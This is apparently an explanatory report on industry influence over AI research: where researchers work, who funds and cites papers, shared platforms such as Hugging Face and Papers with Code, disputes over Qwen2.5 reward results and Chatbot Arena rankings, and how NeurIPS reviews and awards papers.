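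University researchers still write most papers on artificial intelligence. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected the 2021 to 2025 preprints filed under artificial intelligence on arXiv, the main preprint website in computing. The yearly number rose from about 12,500 to 44,800 in the boom that followed ChatGPT. They used a language model to sort the authors' institutions into universities and companies. It could not place about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of these by hand for each year and divided up the rest in the same proportions. After this adjustment, university researchers working without company co-authors wrote 64 per cent of the papers in both 2021 and 2025.

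These results are compatible, because a university group can write a paper about a model it could never have afforded to train. But papers are also a poor guide to where researchers work. Akcigit and colleagues matched government payroll records to 42,000 people in the United States who had published mainly on AI and related topics. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, while industry's share of papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent over roughly the same period. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average university researcher wrote about two and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of the period, and about four and a half times as many at the end.

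The payroll study counts every employer that isn't a university, college or similar school as industry, so a researcher who leaves a university for a hospital is counted as moving to industry. The study also identifies people through their papers, so it misses anyone who has worked only on unpublished projects. It ends in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### Who takes up a topic first

Companies seem to have taken up some fast-rising topics before universities did, which employing most of the researchers would not guarantee. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) analysed 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019 from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. It counted how many used "adversarial", which refers to networks that learn by competing with each other and to inputs designed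 to fool a network, and how many used "reinforcement", which refers to reinforcement learning. Both topics were rising fast at the time. University papers reached a given level of use about two years after company papers did. Company papers also drew more citations in every year.

Two keywords are weak evidence. DeepMind had made its name with reinforcement learning, so one company may account for a good part of the result. The list of companies also includes the Vector Institute, a non-profit in Toronto, and Data61, which belongs to Australia's national science agency. But Hagendorff and Meding found similar patterns for "deep" and "convolution", so the lead probably isn't an accident of the original two keywords.

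Even if companies really did lead by two years, they may not have chosen the topics. Generative adversarial networks, which did much to make "adversarial" a common word in the field, came from a group at the University of Montreal in 2014. Companies seem to have been quicker to adopt a university's idea. This is roughly what one would expect if some ideas need a critical mass of researchers, as in Kitcher's model. A company can move a whole team to a promising idea in a week, while a professor may have to wait for a grant or a new student.

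The citations are also hard to interpret because, as Hagendorff and Meding note, companies hire successful academics, whose papers might be well cited wherever they work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* gives this explanation some support. In its large database of publications, young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move to companies, and after the move their work tended to be less novel and to have less impact. Companies could therefore have better-cited papers than universities even if moving to a company does not increase a researcher's citations.

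Hiring by companies may have changed who has influence. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) covers 14,686 papers from five vision conferences between 2010 and 2019 and ranks their authors by position in the co-authorship network. In 2010, 20 per cent of the top 100 had a company affiliation, and by 2019 nearly 60 per cent did. Most of the papers still came from universities, but the best-connected researchers increasingly worked for companies, at least part of the time.

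### Whether company research is narrower

If companies favour a small set of methods and also attract the most influential people, the whole field might become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using the text of AI preprints to measure how varied their topics were. Variety grew at first, as researchers tried deep learning in new settings, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and public institutes, concentrating on language, vision and information retrieval, which matter to internet businesses.

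In what looks like the opposite result, Kotseruba and colleagues found that company and academic computer vision papers covered a similar mix of topics. They used a program to sort the papers into 20 topics, such as face recognition, object tracking and depth estimation.

The two results can both be true. Klinger and colleagues found that companies concentrate on certain areas, including vision, so a study of vision alone can't show whether companies neglect other areas. The 20 topics are also mostly tasks, and a field can keep all its tasks while dropping most of its methods. After 2012, researchers could keep working on face recognition and object tracking but switch to neural networks for both.

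*A narrowing of AI research?* also found that elite US universities, which tend to collaborate with companies, had fairly narrow research profiles. Smaller institutions may therefore do more than their share to keep the field varied. Universities as a whole may do less than some people hope to study the topics that companies neglect, because the universities with the most money and prestige seem to be the most like companies.

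None of this establishes that companies caused the narrowing. Deep learning worked very well in the 2010s, so researchers without company ties also had good reasons to switch to it. Companies may have specialized in it because they had the data and chips it needed, and the rest of the field might have converged on it more slowly without them.

### Following the money

Another approach is to look at who funds the research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, did this using the funders named in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half. The figures exclude NeurIPS, one of the most important conferences in the field, because it was missing from the database.

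These shares are far below the 38 per cent of papers with a company co-author, because company researchers don't normally thank their employer for a grant. Hagendorff and Meding, in contrast, found a company's name in the acknowledgements of 15 to 20 per cent of papers whose authors were all academics. They searched for any mention, so thanking a friend at Microsoft for comments would count, as would acknowledging a research grant. Only three of the more than ten thousand papers they studied had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

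Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages are misleading because they were calculated by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers, which favours small groups. The index is the largest number h for which h papers in the group have at least h citations each. A group of 100 papers with 50 citations each has an index of 50, or half its papers. If the group doubles to 200 such papers, the index is still 50, or a quarter of its papers. There were about five times as many papers with other funding as with company funding. Median citation counts are a safer comparison, and they were 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none. Company-funded papers therefore do seem to get more attention, though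 their lead over papers with other funding is smaller by this measure.

The paper's title also says that company-funded work is more insular and more biased towards recent research. The results barely support either claim. Company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than average, but this preference for citing their own group was even stronger in the other two groups. Company-funded papers cited works that were 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for works cited by papers without funding.

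| Measure | Year | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten AI conferences that acknowledge company funding | 2022 | 9% |
| AI preprints with at least one company author | 2025 | 36% |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author | 2020 | 38% |
| US AI researchers employed outside universities | 2019 | 68% |
| Notable models that companies built alone | 2025 | 92% |

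Affiliation, funding and citations each capture part of a company's influence, but even together they miss some of it. Suppose a professor's group uses a government grant to study a model that Meta has released, with software that Meta maintains. The paper has only academic authors and a public funder, so by affiliation and funding it is independent of companies. Its citations would show that the group relied on Meta's work. But they wouldn't show whether the group would have studied something else if Meta had released nothing, and the claim that companies set the agenda depends on that. A citation can also mean several things. Many papers cite the one that introduced PyTorch, Meta's free software for building neural networks, simply because they use the software.

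### How much companies and universities work together

Before 2020, teams of academic and company researchers were the fastest-growing part of the field. Their share of papers at the vision conferences rose from 15 per cent in 2010 to 37 per cent in 2019, while the share by company authors alone stayed between 2 and 6 per cent. Most of the papers counted as evidence that companies were taking over the conferences in those years therefore had academic authors too.

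That growth may have stopped. In Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures for preprints, mixed teams wrote 27 per cent of the papers in 2021 and 28 per cent in 2025. They also compare the share of mixed papers with what one would expect if authors chose their colleagues at random. If a fraction a of authors are academics and the rest work for companies, the chance that a team of k people includes both is

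1 − aᵏ − (1 − a)ᵏ.

If there were three academics for every company researcher and teams of five formed at random, about 76 per cent of papers would include both groups. If only 25 per cent did, the ratio of actual to expected mixed papers would be 0.33. Maganur and Kejriwal found a ratio between about 0.33 and 0.47 in most months after their adjustment, and they conclude that academics and company researchers are keeping apart.

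Random mixing is a very demanding standard, though. People mostly write papers with nearby colleagues or their own students, so researchers at any two universities would also fall short of it. The lack of change is more informative, because teams have grown, which should have made mixed papers more common even if nobody's habits changed, but the increase was very small.

### What happens to people who leave

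Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to leave universities. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the best-paid 1 per cent in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period. Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22 per cent after inflation, partly because the later group includes more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

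The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose by about half from the start of the 2010s, to 3.4 per cent. This is a small fraction, but about 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later, so the losses accumulate. After 2017, researchers under 40 moved increasingly to large, long-established firms, while their moves to other firms didn't increase. This shift coincided with the arrival of the transformer, which gave an advantage to whoever had the most data and chips, but other things changed in those years too.

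Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry with academics who changed universities, to see how a move affects a researcher's work. Both groups had been willing to move, so they were more alike than academics who left and academics who stayed would be. The researchers studied moves from 2004 to 2018, matched people by age, field and year of move, and followed each person from three years before the move to three years after. The two groups had been on similar paths before they moved.

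Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing roughly 65 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the others, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, but from a very low base, and their chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. They earned 63 per cent more than people who had changed universities. For scientists in general, the earnings premium for the same move was 23 per cent.

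The comparison can't fully rule out that some of these people moved because they were tired of writing papers. Either way, much less of their work enters the public record, which in Polanyi's account is how everyone else knows what to do next. A patent discloses an invention but also stops others from using it freely.

Some academics work for companies while keeping their university posts. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, and the true figure is probably higher because payroll records miss most consulting. Companies have also begun to recruit from other fields. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic and that Alexander Imas joined Google, all on leave from their universities. All three had published research on the economic benefits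 that very advanced AI might bring. Such jobs offer money, as well as data and computing power that no university has, but they also mean that these economists will study the effects of AI while working for companies that sell it.

### What the field gets from companies

Universities have gained a great deal from company research. Without companies, academic researchers would probably have more independence but considerably worse tools. Google researchers invented the transformer and published it. Much of academic machine learning runs on PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, both of which are free. Some companies also release trained models with open weights, so university groups can study systems they could never have built.

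It is also unclear whether academics pay more attention to the public interest than company researchers do. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* argues that universities often put it first, while companies have to think about profit. Hagendorff and Meding checked how often papers used words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security", and found a difference of only about three percentage points between university and company papers. A word count is a crude test, since a paper can mention privacy in one sentence and not discuss it further. But if the two groups cared about very different things, the difference should have been larger.

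The stronger argument for keeping capable researchers outside companies is that somebody has to check the companies' work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, were able to test commercial face recognition systems and showed that they had racial and gender biases. Outsiders will find it harder to check a model if they can't access it or build anything comparable. Nur Ahmed, who studies the subject at MIT, suggested to MIT Sloan an international effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would also give talented people in more countries a way into the field.

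Akcigit and colleagues add that universities are well placed to do slow work on making AI robust and safe, which companies may neglect because it isn't profitable. They don't test this claim with their data. It is plausible for problems that no customer would pay to have solved, but some safety problems also make a product worse, and companies have a commercial reason to work on those.

### What researchers are allowed to say

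Companies have become more secretive about how they make their models. Stanford HAI counts 80 notable models from 2025 whose developers withheld the training code, and four whose developers made it open source. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Without the code, other researchers can't repeat the training or find out which of a developer's choices mattered. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are also losing interest in conferences, because they can publish reports on their own websites and still attract plenty of readers without peer review.

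By 2023, Google had decided to put its products before its papers. A newer dispute is about what its employees may say. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration at DeepMind's London offices over legally binding limits on speech. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post story, explains that most of the staff had signed a broad non-disparagement agreement when they joined. Dozens of them discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. One employee told the Post that the public had a right to know about the technology, and that people often learn about its harms only when staff speak up. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the agreement.

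A ban on disparagement affects how research priorities get corrected. A professor who thinks the field is working on the wrong problem can say so at a conference, as Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht did in their alchemy speech, but an employee who thinks the same about the company's research may have to say so only internally. Such a ban doesn't prohibit publishing research, and the complaint doesn't show that DeepMind has suppressed any particular finding.

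Companies have also tried to control what outsiders publish about them. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the independent groups that test their models publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto reports by the METR staff it had let in, but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with its own outside assessors that let it remove confidential information and ask for delays.

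The worry about secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen how a lab trains its models could save a rival months of work. But the details that would help a rival may also be the ones outsiders most need to judge whether the lab is right about its own progress, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

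## Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code

Companies have become more secretive, but researchers still give away a huge amount of machine learning work, mostly through a few websites. These sites make some kinds of work much easier than others, although nobody there tells researchers what to study. A student with three months and one graphics card usually has to choose work that takes little time and computing power.

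### From a preprint to the next paper

Suppose a group has invented a new way to train image models. The method typically reaches other researchers in four steps:

1. The group posts a preprint on arXiv.
2. It puts its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. Users can mark a project with a star, and GitHub displays the total.
3. It uploads the trained model to Hugging Face, which displays how often people have downloaded each model. Fetching and running one takes a few lines of code.
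4. Other researchers look for something to build on and pick a method whose code works and whose model fits their machines. Their papers then bring it more stars, downloads and citations.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a filter, added in June, that shows users only the models their own hardware can run.

Available code can give researchers a strong reason to choose less promising ideas. Suppose a student has twelve weeks, and testing an idea takes one week if the code exists and four if the student has to write it. Each idea with existing code has a 5 per cent chance of producing a publishable result, and each idea without it has a 10 per cent chance. Testing twelve ideas with existing code gives a 46 per cent chance of at least one publishable result, while testing three without it gives 27 per cent.

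*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examines the papers that five leading conferences accepted from 2021 to 2025. Papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, which may be partly because stronger groups are more likely to share code. When projects acknowledged earlier code, 81.5 per cent of the acknowledgements went to a fifth of the repositories. The share of papers with code fell at all five conferences in 2025. A method can still be usable without public code, but few students have time to rebuild one. In an earlier test cited in the paper, one researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 63.5 per cent.

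### Who owns the platforms

| Platform | Owner | Who pays | What it ranks or displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | An independent non-profit since July 2026 | Foundations, universities, donors | New papers by subject and date |
| GitHub | Microsoft, since 2018 | Microsoft and paying users | Stars, trending projects |
| Hugging Face | A private company | Investors and paying users | Downloads, likes, trending models and papers |
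| Papers with Code, until July 2025 | Meta | Meta | Leaderboards of the best scores |

Google, Amazon and Nvidia were among the investors who put $235 million into Hugging Face in 2023, so large technology companies own or help fund every platform in the table except arXiv.

arXiv is remarkably cheap. Physics Today (2026) reports that it cost about $6.7 million to run in the 2025 fiscal year, which comes to a little over $20 for each new paper. OpenAI spent roughly a thousand times as much on computing in 2024. Even so, arXiv ran a deficit of $297,000, which Cornell University's technology campus covered until it could no longer afford to. Some donors in Europe and Asia had also been reluctant to send their money to an American university. Under the new arrangement, according to arXiv's *Board of Directors* page, Cornell and the Simons Foundation each appoint four directors and remain founding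 members until July 2031. Since arXiv doesn't rank papers by popularity or score, it probably steers researchers less than the other platforms do.

### How PyTorch displaced its rivals

Most of the code on these platforms depends on a framework, a software library that calculates how to adjust a network's weights and sends the computations to the chips. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) lists Theano, Torch7, Caffe and MXNet as the common choices of the mid-2010s. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, followed with PyTorch about a year later.

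TensorFlow originally made users describe a whole calculation before running it. PyTorch ran each line as it came, like ordinary Python code. This suited researchers who were experimenting, because they could stop halfway, inspect a number and change the network. Google made line-by-line execution the default in TensorFlow in 2019, but by then many researchers had moved to PyTorch. Facebook had merged its other framework, Caffe2, into PyTorch in 2018 (*Studying the Impact of TensorFlow and PyTorch Bindings*, 2024).

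In 2023, about 80 per cent of the NeurIPS papers that named a framework used PyTorch, while TensorFlow was still slightly ahead in a survey of software developers. On Kaggle, Google's data science contest site, PyTorch began to overtake TensorFlow only in late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025). Researchers seem to have switched first because they gain most from using the same framework as the code they want to extend. Once most new code was in PyTorch, anyone who preferred another framework had to translate it.

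In 2022, Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation whose board included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so several companies that depend on PyTorch share responsibility for looking after it. Meta made no such arrangement for Papers with Code.

### The life and death of Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic and his colleagues launched Papers with Code in 2018 to link papers to code that implements them. They soon added leaderboards, each for a specific task, dataset and measure, such as accuracy in image classification on ImageNet. Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019) reported more than 500 leaderboards and 950 tasks that February. Benchmarks already dominated the field, but the site let newcomers find the best result on a benchmark and the code behind it in about a minute.

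Facebook bought Papers with Code in December 2019. The founders promised that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource," according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). At first the purchase gave the site more influence. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced that NeurIPS had made the site's checklist part of its code submission process. The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code had already risen from about 50 to 75 per cent between 2018 and 2019, so that increase can't be attributed to the site.

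Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025 and redirected its address to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face. The site had already been declining. On the forum Hacker News in June 2026, a commenter who claimed to have handled the purchase and managed the team wrote that Meta had abandoned the original mission and let the site "rot".

CodeSOTA, a rival tracker, notes in *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) that a frozen copy of the data survives. López-Moreno and colleagues nevertheless think part of the loss is permanent, especially links to code by people other than a paper's authors. Volunteers had contributed many of these links, and no author had a duty to keep them.

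One replacement for Papers with Code came in February 2026, when Hugging Face announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that benchmark datasets could have leaderboards attached. Users can submit results, but López-Moreno and colleagues object that Hugging Face requires a model to be public on its own site and to work with its evaluation tools, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from anywhere. In June, Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, presented a revival of Papers with Code on Hacker News. AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards, and he was checking the results himself. By default, the site orders papers by how fast their code is gaining stars on GitHub, so a reader who starts there will see what other people are already looking at, much like the followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations.

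After the closure, some groups built their own records of results. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) automatically collects results on networks of linked items, such as web pages. One of its datasets, Cornell, has long been popular. In 57.3 per cent of the papers that report results on it, every more elaborate method scores lower than the best known score for a very simple neural network. Many authors therefore claimed progress by comparing their method with a weak version of the simple one. The collection draws on papers from 2022 to 2024, when Papers with Code was still running, so a public leaderboard evidently didn't make authors use the strongest comparison, and its closure can't explain the problem.

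The damage can be worse when a company changes a tool without closing it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, a free Google service that scores how abusive a comment is. Google had retrained its model without announcing it, and researchers' results shifted. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a field should own the tools it measures with. They think the obstacle is how little researchers value the work this takes, not technical difficulty. Maintaining a leaderboard helps thousands of people slightly and earns the maintainer few citations. Meta maintained the Papers with Code leaderboards for several years and had no obligation to continue.

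### How concentrated downloads are

Stanford HAI counts about 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025. Only 206,880, or less than 4 per cent, had at least ten stars. The United States' share of these projects fell from nearly 80 per cent in 2011 to 32 per cent in 2025, but American projects still hold about 43 per cent of all stars. The figures omit Gitee and GitCode, two Chinese alternatives to GitHub, so they understate China's contribution.

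In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities began to adapt image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In the last year of the data, Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads and American models for 15.8 per cent, the first time China had led.

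One measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so three companies with 20 per cent each add 0.12 to the index, while sixty with 1 per cent each add 0.006. The ten largest developers in the final year had shares between 2.2 and 16.4 per cent, which gives an index of about 0.05. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. By that standard the platform is not highly concentrated, although Longpre and colleagues found that concentration had begun to rise again in 2025.

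The figure depends heavily on who is credited with each download. The largest developer on that list, lmstudio-community, mainly repackages other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers. Groups of this kind accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Downloads of a repackaged Alibaba model count for the repackager in one ranking and for Alibaba in another. In the comparison between countries, more than half of the downloads went to models from individuals or online groups with no assigned country, so China's lead over the United States applies to only part of the total.

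Longpre and colleagues also counted only one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads and, in most comparisons, ignored models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. Stanford HAI uses the same records but counts only each week's 200 most downloaded models, which make up 49.6 per cent of downloads. It reports that text generators had 42 per cent of downloads in 2025, while a table by Longpre and colleagues gives 20 per cent, probably because the table includes older models. Four members of Longpre's team work for Hugging Face, which gave the team better data than outsiders could get but also a stake in the subject. Download counts also don't show what people did with the models.

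Model sizes are consistent with the idea that people build on what they can run. Models downloaded in 2025 averaged about 20 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million. A few users download very large models, while most choose ones that would fit on a laptop.

### When everyone tests the same model

A popular default can affect what researchers find as well as what they study. In 2025, many university groups were working on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. They needed a model that was good at mathematics, small enough to run and free to modify, and they usually chose Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

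In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards that should have taught it little or nothing. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What the program rewarded | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
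| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

With Qwen, rewarding at random worked nearly three-quarters as well as rewarding correct answers. But with Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, rewarding at random or rewarding wrong answers helped little or made the models worse. The team also retested two published training methods that had done well on Qwen and found that they often failed on other models.

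Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. Shao and colleagues noticed that it often solved problems by writing computer code, and was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did and 28 per cent when it didn't. Training with almost any reward made it write code more often. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML in 2026 attributes the effect to a safety limit in the training method, which stops any word's probability from changing by more than a set proportion in one step. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a word at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

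Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen2.5's training data included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama. It never did so for problems published after its release. On arithmetic problems they newly generated, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards make the model more likely to retrieve memorised answers.

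The completion test is strong evidence of memorization, but memorization may not be the whole cause. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), also describes evidence that the limit's effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too, perhaps because strong models benefit from almost any training. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain only raised its score to what it could already reach with a better prompt.

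Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that most papers asking whether this kind of training works had used Qwen2.5. If the result depends on a peculiarity of Qwen, ten such papers are all wrong for the same reason, even though they may look like independent confirmations. Each group had sensible reasons to choose Qwen, including easy comparison with everyone else's results, so nobody at Alibaba had to plan for them all to use it.

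The dispute would be easier to settle if Alibaba had published Qwen's training data, but few developers now publish theirs. Models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022, but only about 39 per cent by 2025.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, so that a model with score A should beat one with score B with probability

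1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Within two years the ranking had become the best known in the industry.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and reported that the operators let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. New votes after release could correct that error, but they would not correct for a company picking the version that best suits the voters' taste, which may differ from what other users need.

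The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In one experiment, replacing 70 per cent of a model's training mix with Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The operators had also dropped 205 of 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

The operators rejected much of this. Ion Stoica, one of the site's founders, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The organization said that any company could submit more models, and that a rival that submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly. It also said it had published information about private testing since March 2024, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not try. But it agreed to change how it chose which models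 to show.

The reply about fairness is weak if small developers didn't know how much testing was possible. Singh and colleagues say they learned this only when they asked why the site so rarely showed their model to voters. They disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had a stake in the matter. But their main proposal, that the operators publish every score, would do little harm to an honest developer.

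### Can volunteers direct a large project?

Volunteers have twice tried to build large language models in the open. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group whose members wanted a free equivalent of GPT-3. It had no formal plan. Somebody proposed a project, and whoever was interested joined. The group assembled the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and in 2022 released a model with 20 billion parameters.

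That was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Volunteers could write code and collect text in their spare time, but they depended on Google and the cloud company CoreWeave for computing power. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and turned more towards studying models. It may have influenced other researchers most through its data and its free testing software. Hugging Face used the software for its own leaderboard.

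BigScience was a more organized effort, in which Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers from 2021 to 2022. France provided roughly €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Working groups handled data, design, testing and the licence. The design group compared options by training small models. The data group started with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, and let any three fluent participants add another if they agreed to find and check its sources. A company choosing languages by market size would probably have made a different list. The project produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

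But the volunteers had one chance to train BLOOM. They began in March 2022, the month DeepMind published its finding that such models needed far more data. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's Chinchilla had used 20, and much smaller open models soon outperformed BLOOM. A company could apply this finding to its next model, but BigScience had used up its supercomputer time. Its members had shown that they could make decisions together when somebody else paid for the computer, but no volunteer project of similar size followed.

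### Open-weight models in late 2026

Companies, most of them Chinese, now make the leading open-weight models. Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among these models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had released the model's weights on 4 November. The best open-weight models remain some months behind the best closed ones.

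These companies can also stop releasing weights. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max. The company did not release the model's weights. Researchers who built on earlier Qwen models are better off than the users of Papers with Code were, because nobody can take back weights they have already downloaded. They can keep using those models, but their results will gradually apply less to the newest ones.

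## NeurIPS: what a conference can and cannot decide

Downloads and stars can spread a method quickly, but they rarely get its inventor a job. To get one, most machine learning researchers still need papers accepted at conferences, which play the role that journals play in other sciences. The largest is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in Denver in 1987 with about 600 scientists and 90 papers. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts attendance in December 2026 at about 35,000 and counts 7,896 papers in the main track.

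A professor with two hundred applicants for a doctoral place can't read all their papers, and neither can a hiring committee or a grant panel, so they all rely partly on where the papers appeared. This shortcut is partly official in China, where the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, sorts conferences into classes that universities use in promotion and performance reviews, according to the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*). myhuiban's *Conference Information* lists NeurIPS in class A, the highest class. The pressure to publish starts before graduate school. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, reports on an appeal for "slow research" that asked university teachers not to select graduate students by how many papers they had published. Online opinion turned sharply against the appeal within a month.

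### Who holds which power

The NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit in California, is legally responsible for the conference, and its board appoints the people who run each year's meeting. Programme chairs set the rules of review and make the final decisions on papers. Each area chair oversees a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision on each paper. Reviewers, mostly researchers with submissions of their own, each read and score a handful of papers. Workshops and special tracks have separate chairs.

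The people with the most authority see the least of each submission they decide on. *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2021) lists two programme chairs, 92 area chairs and 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 submissions, or about 18 submissions per area chair and 839 per programme chair.

Submissions rose to 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, but the share accepted barely changed, from 24.7 per cent in 2014 to 24.5 per cent in 2025. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reported 5,290 acceptances and described the rate as on par with previous years. If the organisers accepted a similar share in 2026, they must have received about 32,000 submissions.

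The organisers decide roughly how selective to be, but reviewers can only choose from what authors submit, so topics can change quickly. Sokolov and Kogan compared the abstracts accepted by ICLR in April 2026 with those accepted by NeurIPS in December. The share that mentioned coding agents more than doubled, as did the share on GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. The share on chain-of-thought reasoning fell by about 40 per cent. No chair had asked for these changes. The numbers are small, though, with GPU kernels going from 6 papers to 22.

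Programme chairs have more discretion over prizes. In 2026 they started with about 85 candidates for the main-track awards, roughly 15 nominated by area chairs and the other 70 chosen for their high reviewer scores (NeurIPS, 2026). The programme chairs cut the list to 14 by vote, heard each paper's area chair argue for it, and picked four winners and two runners-up. One winner, from a team at Nvidia, presents a recipe for training reasoning models. Another settles a question in learning theory that had been open since the 1990s, and a third helps ecologists decide which wildlife recordings an expert should check. This range suggests that the committee wasn't rewarding only fashionable work, but six prizes among 7,896 papers are too few to change what many researchers work on.

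### Two committees, the same papers

Polanyi believed that scientists' overlapping judgements of each other's work keep up a common standard. NeurIPS has tested something close to this twice.

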